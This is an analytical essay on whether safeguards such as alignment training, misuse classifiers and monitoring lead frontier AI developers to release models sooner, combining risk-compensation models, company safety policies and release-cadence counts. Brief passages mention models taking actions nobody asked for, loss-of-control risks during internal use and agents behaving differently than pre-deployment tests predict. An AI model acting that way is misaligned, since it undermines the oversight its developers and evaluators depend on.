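# Whether AI safeguards lead developers to release frontier models faster

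## What it means for a safeguard to pay for a faster release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, program, analyse images and operate a computer. The same abilities could help a criminal break into a network or a novice work towards a biological weapon, and a model may also take actions that nobody asked for. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that lower the harm a model is likely to do. Alignment training, for example, trains a model to act on its developers' intentions. A misuse classifier is a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Monitoring and limits on who gets access are also safeguards.

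A developer that has made a model safer can keep its old release plans, so that the public gets the full reduction in risk. Or it can release models sooner or more often, or release a more powerful model than it otherwise would have, and so give up some of that reduction for speed. People disagree about how much this happens. Some think safeguards do lead developers to release faster. Others think competition and cheaper development set the pace, and safeguards have little effect. Still others think safety requirements delay releases.

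### From a trained model to a public launch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the life of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train a base model with broad knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Third, in post-training, they refine the base model, usually alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Alignment training happens mostly at this stage. Fourth, they combine the model with other software into a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers typically add a misuse classifier at this stage. Fifth, they deploy the system, and sixth, they monitor and update the model once people are using it.

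The stages overlap in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses three broader stages: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. It cautions that AI agents, which carry out many steps with little supervision, blur the boundaries between stages, and that pre-deployment tests alone are a poor guide to how agents will behave in use.

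A company can deploy a model to its own staff long before any customer can use it. Release here means only making the model available to selected customers or the public. A release is gated when the developer limits it to vetted users, or holds it back, until a safeguard or approval is in place.

Many large developers have published policies on when they will withhold a model until it has adequate safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy in December 2025. Typically, the company names a capability threshold, such as being able to give a beginner real help with a known biological weapon, and commits to the safeguards that a model past that threshold must have. Under OpenAI's policy, the company does not deploy a model at the level called High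 until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model at the level called Critical also needs safeguards during development. Under a rule like this, adequate safeguards allow the company to release a model it would otherwise have to withhold. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Around a launch, developers usually publish a system card (some call it a model card), which reports on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. External evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK government's AI Security Institute usually test the model as well. The time evaluators have with the model before its release is the testing window.

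Until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo thinks this is too late, since some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. Apollo has an interest here, as it is working to become the kind of embedded evaluator it recommends. Practice has begun to change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company now gives a METR team access much like an employee's and also works with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, among them Apollo, METR and Goodfire, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access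 Sam Altman had promised. Evaluators who work inside a company all year have no obvious start date for testing a given model, so testing windows will probably become harder to measure as access improves.

With this many steps, "delay" can mean several things. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and press accounts of it disagree about what he had postponed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the six-week delay applied to a model's public release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that it applied to pre-training, which moved from November to January. The second account is more likely right, because Amodei treated two other holds separately in the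 passage that CyberScoop quotes. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and it had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Only the pause on general release directly delays a release. Starting pre-training late may delay a launch many months away, or the company may make up the time.

### Spending a safety gain

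Drivers whose cars have anti-lock brakes tend to follow the car in front more closely, which gives up some of the safety the brakes add. Taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer is called risk compensation. Economists also call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

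Offsetting is risk compensation by an organisation. Frontier developers have an obvious motive for it, since a few weeks matter a lot in this market. Amodei called his six weeks "substantial" because, as WPXI reported, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Suppose a developer makes four releases a year, each with an expected harm of r (the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). The total expected harm is 4r a year. If a safeguard halves the expected harm of each release and the pace stays the same, the total drops to 2r, a safety gain of 2r. How much of that gain remains depends on how much the developer then speeds up its releases.

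| Situation | Releases a year | Harm per release | Total harm | Share of the gain spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 4 | r | 4r | – |
| Safeguard, same pace | 4 | r/2 | 2r | None |
| Safeguard, faster | 6 | r/2 | 3r | Half |
| Safeguard, faster still | 8 | r/2 | 4r | All |
| Safeguard, fastest | 10 | r/2 | 5r | One and a half times |

Six releases would offset part of the safeguard's reduction in harm, eight would offset all of it, and ten would cause more total harm than four did without the safeguard, even though each model is safer. Formal models of a developer's choice can produce any of these outcomes, depending on their assumptions about the developer's preferences and the risks. Partial offsetting may be a sensible tradeoff, since six models presumably do more good than four and total harm still falls.

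The release rate that cancels a safeguard's benefit depends heavily on how much harm the safeguard removes. If it removes a share s of the harm per release, a developer that started with n releases a year cancels the benefit by making n/(1 − s) releases a year. A developer that started with four would need eight to cancel a safeguard that removes 50% of the harm, and forty to cancel one that removes 90%, which no developer is going to manage with frontier models. If the safeguard removes only 10%, about 4.4 releases a year are enough. The average gap between launches would then shrink from 91 days to 82, a change a company could make without noticing.

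This reasoning assumes that harms simply add up and that every release is alike. Real releases differ, so a count of launches captures only some of the ways developers can use a safety gain.

### What release dates can and cannot reveal

More frequent releases are easy to detect because release cadence, the number of days between one release and the next, is public. There is some disagreement over which launches count as frontier models and whether the release date is when selected customers get access or when the general public does.

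A developer can instead bring each launch forward. Suppose it keeps to four models but cuts weeks of testing from each, and the faults that slip through raise the harm per release from r/2 to 3r/4. The total is then 3r, so half the gain is lost, just as it was with six releases. But outsiders would need to know the company's original launch dates to see this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's delay to pre-training, that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and nobody outside will see the day it starts. The author is hostile to Anthropic, but the point holds for any developer. He also concedes that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

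The last possibility is to release more capable models. Suppose each release of the next generation would carry a harm of 2r without the safeguard and r with it. Four releases then bring the total back to 4r, so the developer has used up the safeguard's entire reduction in harm without releasing any sooner. Benchmark scores would show that the models had become stronger, but not which ones the company would have held back without the safeguard.

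Public release dates show whether a company is releasing models more or less often. They show that a launch came early only if someone discloses the original plan, and they don't show capability at all. They also don't show when a company uses the gain from a safeguard to let its own staff use a model more boldly.

A more serious problem, which affects even the visible case, is that faster releases alone do not show offsetting. A safeguard pays for a faster release only if it causes the developer to release faster. Suppose a developer goes from four releases to six in the year after it built the safeguard in the table. An outsider who sees only the launch dates cannot tell which of several explanations is right. Perhaps the developer would have stayed at four without the safeguard, in which case the two extra releases cancelled half of the safeguard's benefit. Perhaps it would have gone to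 six anyway, because rivals were pressing and the work had become cheaper. Total harm would then have been 6r without the safeguard and is 3r with it, so the extra releases cancelled none of the benefit. Or the developer may have wanted to make eight releases, and the work of meeting a safety standard held it to six.

Whether a safeguard led to a faster release depends on the counterfactual schedule, the release dates the developer would have chosen without the safeguard. Nobody can observe that schedule, so researchers have to infer it, for example from how developers without the safeguard behaved. Releases can also speed up for other reasons. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and WPXI reported that METR's researchers credited much of the speed-up to help from AI. A company in that position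 would probably release faster even if its safeguards had not improved.

### What each view predicts

The three views can still be tested, because each implies a different pattern around releases. Safety-funded acceleration, in which developers offset a safety gain by making releases earlier, more frequent or more capable, should follow the arrival of safeguards. Competition should affect the whole industry at once, and safety requirements should make developers wait before releasing. Amodei described the competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning of a race to the bottom spurred by commercial incentives. In Part 2, he called that race "very real" and added that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

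| Evidence | Safeguards buy speed | Competition sets the pace | Requirements delay releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release cadence | Gaps shorten after a developer gains a safeguard, and less at rivals that lack it | Gaps shorten at most developers together; launches bunch around rivals' launches | Gaps lengthen when a model crosses a threshold or a new rule takes effect |
| Testing windows | Shorten as trust in a safeguard grows | Shorten most when a rival is about to launch | Lengthen as models become more capable |
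| System card timing | On launch day, with the safeguard as a main ground for release | Late or thin when the race is close | On launch day; the launch waits for the card if necessary |
| Outside ratings of safety practice | Better-rated developers release at least as fast as others | Ratings and speed show no steady link | Better-rated developers release more slowly |
| Gated releases | Models go out soon after the safeguard is ready, and stronger ones follow sooner | Gates open when a rival launches, ready or not | Finished models wait for weeks or months, at a cost in sales |

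Some of these predictions overlap. A shrinking testing window fits the first two views about equally well, and a system card published on time fits the first and the third. Evidence about the order of events is more useful, such as whether a developer sped up after it gained a safeguard or after a competitor launched.

Gated releases can be cited in support of both the first and third views. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who thinks requirements delay releases will point to the time it took to build those safeguards. Someone who thinks safeguards speed up releases will reply that the models might not have been released without them. Both may be right, because the requirement delays the release and the safeguard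 that satisfies it shortens the delay. CyberScoop reports that, of two ways to slow AI development, Amodei prefers blocking models that lack matching safeguards over limiting computing power, because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. He is counting on safeguards to shorten the delay, since the incentive is that a better safeguard lets a company proceed sooner.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to a statement from the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The delay is evidence for the third view. For the case to support the first view as well, a new safeguard would have to lead OpenAI to release that model, or a stronger successor, sooner than it otherwise would have.

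## The case that safeguards buy speed

The main argument that safeguards speed up releases is that a company holding back a model because it is dangerous has less reason to wait once the model is safer. This is hard to deny, but people disagree about the size of the effect. Economists have modelled it in detail, while the evidence from AI companies is much thinner and consists mostly of one training technique and a few public statements.

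### One developer with no rivals

The simplest model is in Phil Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People outside the company have already done some amount of safety work, S. A single developer sees S and chooses C, which represents how capable to make its AI system and how widely to deploy it. An earlier launch would count as a higher C, since more people would have the system by any given date. The system then either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe.

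The chance of avoiding catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is P = e^(−C/S). Survival is certain if the developer deploys nothing dangerous (C = 0), and becomes less likely as C rises, though more slowly when S is large. The developer gets a payoff of C + k if the system turns out safe and zero if there is a catastrophe. The constant k is therefore how much the developer values a world without AI, compared with a catastrophe. A negative k means the developer would prefer a catastrophe to a world without AI.

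The developer chooses C to make its expected payoff, e^(−C/S) × (C + k), as large as possible. One more unit of capability raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers survival by a proportion 1/S. At the best choice the two are equal, so C + k = S, which means C = S − k. (If S is smaller than k, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain.) Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives

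P = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

When k is zero, survival is e^(−1), about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. When k is positive, k/S shrinks as safety work grows, so survival falls. More safety work raises survival only when k is negative.

The table shows how doubling safety work from S = 2 to S = 4 affects three developers. The last column gives the share of the safety gain that each developer uses up by choosing a higher C.

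| k | Choice of C | Survival before | Survival after, if C had stayed the same | Actual survival after | Share of the gain spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, then 3 | 61% | 78% | 47% | 1.8 times |
| 0 | 2, then 4 | 37% | 61% | 37% | All |
| −1 | 3, then 5 | 22% | 47% | 29% | Three quarters |

The developer in the top row rationally accepts a lower chance of survival because the prize has grown. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, compared with 1.56 if it had stayed at C = 1.

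Trammell explains the result by comparing safety work to a price cut. Twice the safety work lets the developer have twice the capability at the same chance of survival. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper will buy more of them but may well buy fewer potatoes. Likewise, the developer will choose more capability but may well accept a lower chance of survival. He also uses the history of aviation as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

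He considers a positive k the more typical case. This seems right for an ordinary launch decision too, since the bad outcome in the formula could be a scandal that ruins the company rather than the end of the world. In that case, k would be the value of continuing to sell its existing models, which is clearly positive if they are profitable.

I am still wary of the backfire result because it depends on the formula for survival. Full offsetting at k = 0 is fairly robust. In the comments, Trammell tries P = 1 − C²/S, and survival stays at two thirds whatever S is. He also says his results hold for P = S/(C + S), but they don't. Under that formula, once S is larger than k, the developer always gains from more capability, so it raises capability as far as technology allows and any further safety work only helps.

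If a developer fixes its plans before the safety work is done, it doesn't offset the added safety by releasing faster, so the odds of survival improve. In practice, companies respond with a lag, which Trammell notes makes the effect easy to miss. A researcher who sees no faster launches a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about the paper's long-run effect.

A developer's beliefs about a safeguard can matter more than how well it works. A developer with k = 1 that thinks safety work is twice as effective as it is would choose C = 3 when S = 2, which lowers the true chance of survival from 61% to 22%. AI developers could easily make this mistake, since Bengio and colleagues report limited evidence on how well the safety measures that leading developers have adopted work in the long term.

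### How much restraint there is to relax

So far we have assumed that a developer can always gain by pushing capability further. In reality, technology and cost set a limit beyond which a developer wouldn't go even if safety were no concern. A developer already at that limit cannot use a safety gain to increase capability.

Suppose the limit is C = 3 and k = 1. As safety work (S) rises from 2 to 4, the developer moves from C = 1 to the limit, and survival falls from 61% to 47%, as before. After that C stays at 3, so survival rises to 61% when S reaches 6 and to 78% when S reaches 12. More safety work therefore lowers survival at first and raises it later, and in this example safety work has to triple before survival returns to its starting level.

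This could explain why offsetting varies so much between activities. An airline gains little from flying recklessly, so passengers keep most of the benefit of safer planes. In NASCAR stock-car racing, driving slightly faster can win a race, and Trammell cites studies that found strong risk compensation there.

His conjecture about AI follows from the same reasoning. When he wrote the post, he thought that safety concerns were barely holding developers back, so safeguards could do little to speed them up and offsetting was probably weak. He expected that to change if companies became able to build systems with enormous benefits and large risks, because developers would then hold back a lot and each safeguard would lead them to hold back less.

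A commenter on the post doubted that this stage would ever come. The commenter thought the world might go "full steam ahead" until AI either succeeds or ends in disaster, in which case safety work is simply good. Much technical safety work, the commenter added, also helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes an unusually optimistic developer less likely to press ahead. Trammell accepted that offsetting is less of a concern for this kind of safety work, and said he had no firm view on how large the effect is for AI.

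By late 2026, though, developers had some restraint to relax. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. These cases resemble the corner of the model where S is below k. There, the developer withholds the system, so the public faces no risk from it. Once the safeguard is good enough, the developer releases the system and the risk rises above zero. If the conjecture is right, offsetting should be stronger now than when Trammell wrote. But two companies holding back some models for some months is much milder than the severe restraint he had in mind.

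### Why rivals make it worse

The developer in Trammell's model has no competitors. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe include competitors in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which they set out in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for exploring the model, introduces it by asking how a safety discovery could fail to reduce risk. In the group's example, researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns about it, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

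In the model, a curve shows the best performance each company can get at each level of safety. The discovery raises the curve, so a system with the old performance is now safer. It also makes stronger, riskier systems more attractive than before. Companies compete by moving along the new curve towards higher performance, which can cancel out the whole safety gain.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) give a closely related model with explicit equations in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each company's chance of winning the contest is its share of total performance, p_i/(p_1 + p_2 + …). The odds of a safe outcome rise with spending on safety and, in the usual case, fall as performance rises. How steeply they fall measures the "safety tax", the performance a developer gives up to make its system safe. Solving the full model requires a computer, but a simplified version shows how competition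 offsets a safety gain.

In a model of a race between two companies with no computing costs, only the winner can cause a disaster, and if it does, it loses only the prize. A winner with performance p avoids disaster with probability A/(A + p), where A is the state of safety knowledge. If the rival's performance is q, a company's best choice is p = √(Aq). The companies settle at p = q = A, where neither gains by changing its choice and the chance of disaster is one half.

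If A doubled and both companies kept their old performance, the chance of disaster would fall to one third. But each company can now improve its prospects by raising its performance, and they settle at twice the old level. Each still wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is back at one half, so competition has cancelled the entire gain.

A company without a rival would win this contest whatever its performance, so it would have no reason to push further and would keep all of the added safety. Real monopolists have some reason to push further, because they also earn more from better products, but competition generally adds to the pressure. When a company improves its model, it takes customers from its rival, and when both companies do this, the gains largely cancel out while the extra risk remains. The pressure also applies to release dates. Bengio and colleagues point out that a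 developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious companies.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Jensen and colleagues found that if one company gets computing power so cheaply that nobody else can keep up, it can win while also being safe, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. They also found that giving cheaper computing power to a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe.

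The safety-performance tradeoff model also limits performance. Companies that care little about safety are already near the limit, so they have little room to respond to a new safeguard by raising performance, and their systems become safer. Companies that care somewhat about safety are well below the limit and have the most room to trade the added safety for performance. Modeling Cooperation concludes that for these companies, small safety improvements may encourage more reckless behaviour, and only the largest improvements are sure to help. If that is right, offsetting should be easiest to find at the more careful frontier developers.

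However, the group considers a backfire very unlikely in practice. In its model, a backfire requires a safeguard that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins. Trammell takes the possibility more seriously, but he also thinks offsetting is probably only partial in most cases, since measured safety improvements usually do some good. On the theory alone, I would expect competing developers to offset a large part of a safety gain, but I would want strong evidence before believing they offset more than all of it.

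Competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies deploy too early when being first brings an advantage, but may wait to learn from a rival's experience.

Using a safety gain to develop AI faster doesn't have to be harmful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the leading company's capability is ahead of safety. In one equilibrium, called pacing, both companies keep their capability exactly level with safety. Faster safety research then speeds up AI development one for one, and the risk of disaster stays at zero.

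Faster safety research also makes pacing more attractive than racing. In the simplest case, the yearly risk of disaster is constant once capability is ahead of safety. Both companies then do at least as well by pacing as by racing if that risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both companies advance at full speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year, the risk has to be at least 5% a year when safety moves at half of full speed, but only 2% when it moves at four fifths. However, Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI can. Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal progress until they deploy it, because one of them can build up a lead before the other responds.

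### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. They train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. The resulting model follows instructions better and refuses more harmful requests. Customers want most of the same things, so RLHF is both a safeguard and a way to improve the product.

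RLHF could have sped up releases in two ways. It may have made developers comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have thought too risky. That would be offsetting, which Trammell suggests only as a possibility. Or RLHF may have made models so much more useful that sales and investment grew, speeding up the whole industry. This second effect doesn't depend on risk, since a technique that made models more useful but no safer would also have had it.

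Most of the argument over RLHF has been about the second effect. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his own work on the technique between 2017 and 2020, and rejected arguments that it had done more harm than good. He didn't claim that all RLHF research is helpful, and warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. On its commercial effect, he argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems.

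A reader replying to Christiano's post objected that ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and that RLHF was roughly the only difference between it and the earlier GPT-3. The reader guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation, and credited most of that to RLHF.

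Another commenter in the discussion thought someone else would probably have used RLHF. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. The commenter thought he would "pretty obviously" have used RLHF or something equally good. If nobody had used RLHF, the commenter thought the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well.

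I think Christiano's side is more convincing, at least about his own research. The $10 billion is a guess at the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model than GPT-3 and a free website that anyone could use. To estimate the effect of RLHF research, one has to subtract what imitation learning would have achieved and what other people would have invented a little later, and nobody in the exchange measured either. But the reply is partly right, because if a chatbot needed some training in good behaviour before the public would use it, that kind of training helped start the race, whoever invented it.

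None of this shows that OpenAI released ChatGPT sooner because RLHF had lowered its risks. The same problem applies to any safeguard that also improves the product. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post by a critic of the large AI companies, argues that alignment techniques and tools for inspecting models help companies make their AI products more useful. That may well be true, but it gives a company a commercial reason to adopt them, whatever its view of the risks. A misuse classifier is a cleaner test, because customers gain nothing from having their requests blocked. If a company releases a model sooner once it has a better classifier, lower risk is a much more plausible reason than a better product.

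Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests that the effect may also run the other way, because capabilities research lets a developer that cares about both safety and usefulness achieve more safety. By the same logic, safety research should let it achieve more usefulness. A sensible developer would probably use part of a gain in either one to increase the other.

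### What developers say about safety tools and speed

The clearest statement from a developer linking safety tools to a faster pace is in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of changes to its safety policy. OpenAI wrote that it had built automated evaluations that can "keep up with this faster cadence", and that experts would continue to run deeper tests alongside them.

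In the sentences before this phrase, OpenAI attributes the faster cadence to advances in reasoning, which had allowed it to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It says its evaluations therefore had to scale as well. Read on its own, the phrase sounds like an admission that safety tools make faster releases possible, but in OpenAI's account the pace increased first and testing had to catch up. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also describes the change as an attempt to make testing keep pace with rapid development. The passage therefore fits better with the view that easier development speeds up releases than with the view that safeguards do.

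Automated tests could still have affected the schedule. Suppose expert testing takes three weeks per model and OpenAI refuses to release anything without it. If automation cuts this to one week with equally good results, launches can come two weeks earlier. The safety tool has then sped up releases, but only by making the same check faster. It has not made any model less dangerous, so the company has no reduction in harm to give up. If OpenAI would otherwise have tested less and released on the same date, then automation did not speed up the release, and the public got better-tested models.

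But if the automated tests missed faults that experts would have found, and OpenAI relied on them anyway to launch sooner, the company would be trading safety for speed. It would be doing so by replacing an old safeguard with a worse one, rather than by taking more risk because a new safeguard had made its models safer. The announcement doesn't show which of these happened. To tell, one would have to know what the automated tests replaced and whether the reported cuts in OpenAI's testing time reduced the experts' testing.

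The same announcement lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a change would be a response to competition, and OpenAI could make it even if its own safeguards hadn't improved.

Amodei's statements come closer to the view that safeguards let developers release models faster. Fudenberg and Koh describe his call to pace the frontier as a proposal to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. A company that slows down for that reason presumably means to speed up again once they have caught up. His preference for blocking models that lack matching safeguards and Anthropic's pause on general releases both rely on the same link between safeguards and speed.

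In these statements, the companies accept that safeguards affect timing, which OpenAI does not do in its remark about evaluations. But they don't admit to offsetting. A company that says it will release a model once a safeguard is ready may mean that the safeguard must first reduce the risk to a level the company would have accepted anyway. To admit offsetting, it would have to say that it released a model sooner, or released a more dangerous one, than it would have without the safeguard. Companies have little to gain from saying that in public, so the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that offsetting isn't happening.

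## Release dates and the case that competition sets the pace

Companies say little about why they launch a model when they do, but the launch dates are public. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between Anthropic's releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35 over the same periods. Google's gap widened in 2026.

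In *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), SwiftAlerts used a stricter count, of major releases only, and reached a similar result. It was checking a remark by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models faster while other labs were not, as one would expect if AI had begun to help those two companies build their next models. In the year to June 2026, SwiftAlerts counted six major releases from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since the count began in 2023, and OpenAI's had more than doubled. Google's rate had stayed level until a burst of releases in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's had been steady, and Meta seemed to have stopped.

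Six releases a year means an average gap of 61 days, about twice Segreto's figure for Anthropic. The two counts cover slightly different periods, but most of the difference probably comes from which models each one includes. SwiftAlerts says it leaves out point releases, but it includes Claude Opus 4.8, which looks very much like one.

Both counts also mistakenly omit a Meta frontier model released after Llama 4 in April 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a Meta model called Muse Spark, dated 8 April 2026. On Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, Muse Spark was six points behind the best model of the day. Both counts include Llama 4, which was more than eleven points behind the best model of its day.

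### The same developers under different rules

Epoch publishes release dates and index scores together, up to 13 August 2026, so the gaps between releases can be recounted with fixed rules. One rule counts every date on which a developer launched any model in Epoch's data, however small. A stricter rule counts a launch only if the new model beat the developer's best earlier score. The table below compares the average gaps in days under both rules with Segreto's. The recounts assign each gap to the year in which it ended.

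| Developer | What counts as a release | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Segreto's flagships | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Anthropic | Every launch date | 84 | 66 | 35 |
| Anthropic | New best score for the developer | 147 | 80 | 49 |
| OpenAI | Segreto's flagships | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| OpenAI | Every launch date | 51 | 36 | 35 |
| OpenAI | New best score for the developer | 129 | 72 | 44 |
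| Google | Every launch date | 61 | 31 | 40 |
| Google | New best score for the developer | 121 | 86 | 134 |

Anthropic sped up in both years under all three rules. OpenAI's result is much less clear because, with small models included, it launched about as often in 2026 as in 2025. Segreto's figures for OpenAI therefore mostly show that more of its launches were flagships.

The 44 days for OpenAI's best scores is also too short. OpenAI set its last record in the table on 23 April and had not beaten it by 13 August, 112 days later. With that wait included, it set three records in 245 days, or one every 82 days, which is slower than in 2025. The same correction raises Anthropic's 49 days to 66, still faster than the year before. (This rule is sensitive to noise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in July, missed the record by less than a point, well within Epoch's margin of error.)

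Later reports extend OpenAI's release record to November. Exame (2026) puts the launch of GPT-6 Astra a few days before 6 September. The headline of overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) says that OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on 18 November, though this may not be the exact launch date. OpenAI's main numbered models came about six weeks apart between December 2025 and April 2026, and about ten weeks apart from April to November, a period in which it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

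OpenAI therefore appears to be speeding up if the count runs from 2024 to the spring of 2026, but slowing down if it covers only the months since April.

### New entrants and smaller steps

The figures for the whole industry look more dramatic. By Segreto's count, the average gap between consecutive flagship releases across all developers fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29, then 14, then 8. But this gap can shrink simply because more developers are releasing flagships. If one company launches a model every 60 days and five others start doing the same, the average gap across the industry drops to 10 days even though nobody has sped up.

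The measured pace of releases depends as much on which companies are counted as on which models are. Between 1 January and 13 August 2026, Epoch's table lists launches by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek on 25 different dates, or one every nine days on average. Adding Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and Thinking Machines raises that to 45 dates, or one every five days.

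Segreto attributes the industry-wide trend largely to more companies joining, which he calls a composition effect. This explains why the gap between releases is so short, but it explains less of the fall since 2024. By his figures, the gap shrank between 2024 and 2026 by a factor of 3.6 for the industry, 4 for Anthropic and about 3 for OpenAI. If new entrants had caused most of the fall, the two leaders would have sped up much less than the industry did.

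Releases can also become more frequent without progress speeding up. Epoch finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI launched the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best models without this ability gained 6 points a year. The rise has been nearly linear, so more frequent releases mean a smaller gain from each. A developer that keeps up with the frontier gains about 2 points per release if it releases every 52 days, and 1.3 if it releases every 35 days. Segreto's extrapolation has the industry as a whole releasing a model every day by about 2029 or 2030. A single developer releasing at that rate would gain 0.04 points per release.

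More frequent releases give the public new capabilities only a little sooner. Suppose a developer improves its models steadily and releases the latest version every 60 days. Customers are up to date on launch day and 60 days behind just before the next launch, for an average lag of 30 days. Releasing every 30 days cuts that average to 15. Doubling the number of releases therefore gives the public each improvement about two weeks sooner on average, a one-time gain of 0.6 of a point on Epoch's index.

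This affects estimates of how much of a safeguard's benefit a developer has given up. In the earlier example with r, every release carried the same expected harm, so doubling the number of releases doubled the total. A model barely more capable than the one it replaces probably adds much less harm than the example assumes, although each launch could still introduce new faults.

Anthropic seems to have taken smaller steps between models and also progressed faster. Its best score rose by 15.7 points over six launches between October 2024 and November 2025, and by 12.5 points over seven launches between then and July 2026. The gain per launch fell from 2.6 points to 1.8, but the gap between launches nearly halved, so progress sped up from about 14 points a year to about 19. By these figures, smaller steps account for a little over half of the increase in launch frequency, and faster progress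 accounts for the rest. This split is rough because individual scores have margins of error of two or three points. OpenAI's best score rose at about 12 points a year in both 2025 and the first half of 2026.

### How competition could explain the dates

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), from the newsletter Second Thoughts, describes most current AI progress as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Only five companies, it says, have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a leading model now costs. Segreto thinks that a lab that slowed down would lose customers to its rivals within a quarter. He offers no sales figures, but the claim is plausible for business customers who pay by usage and can switch models easily. A company in this position has a strong reason to release a model as soon as it is worth selling, whether or not its safeguards have improved.

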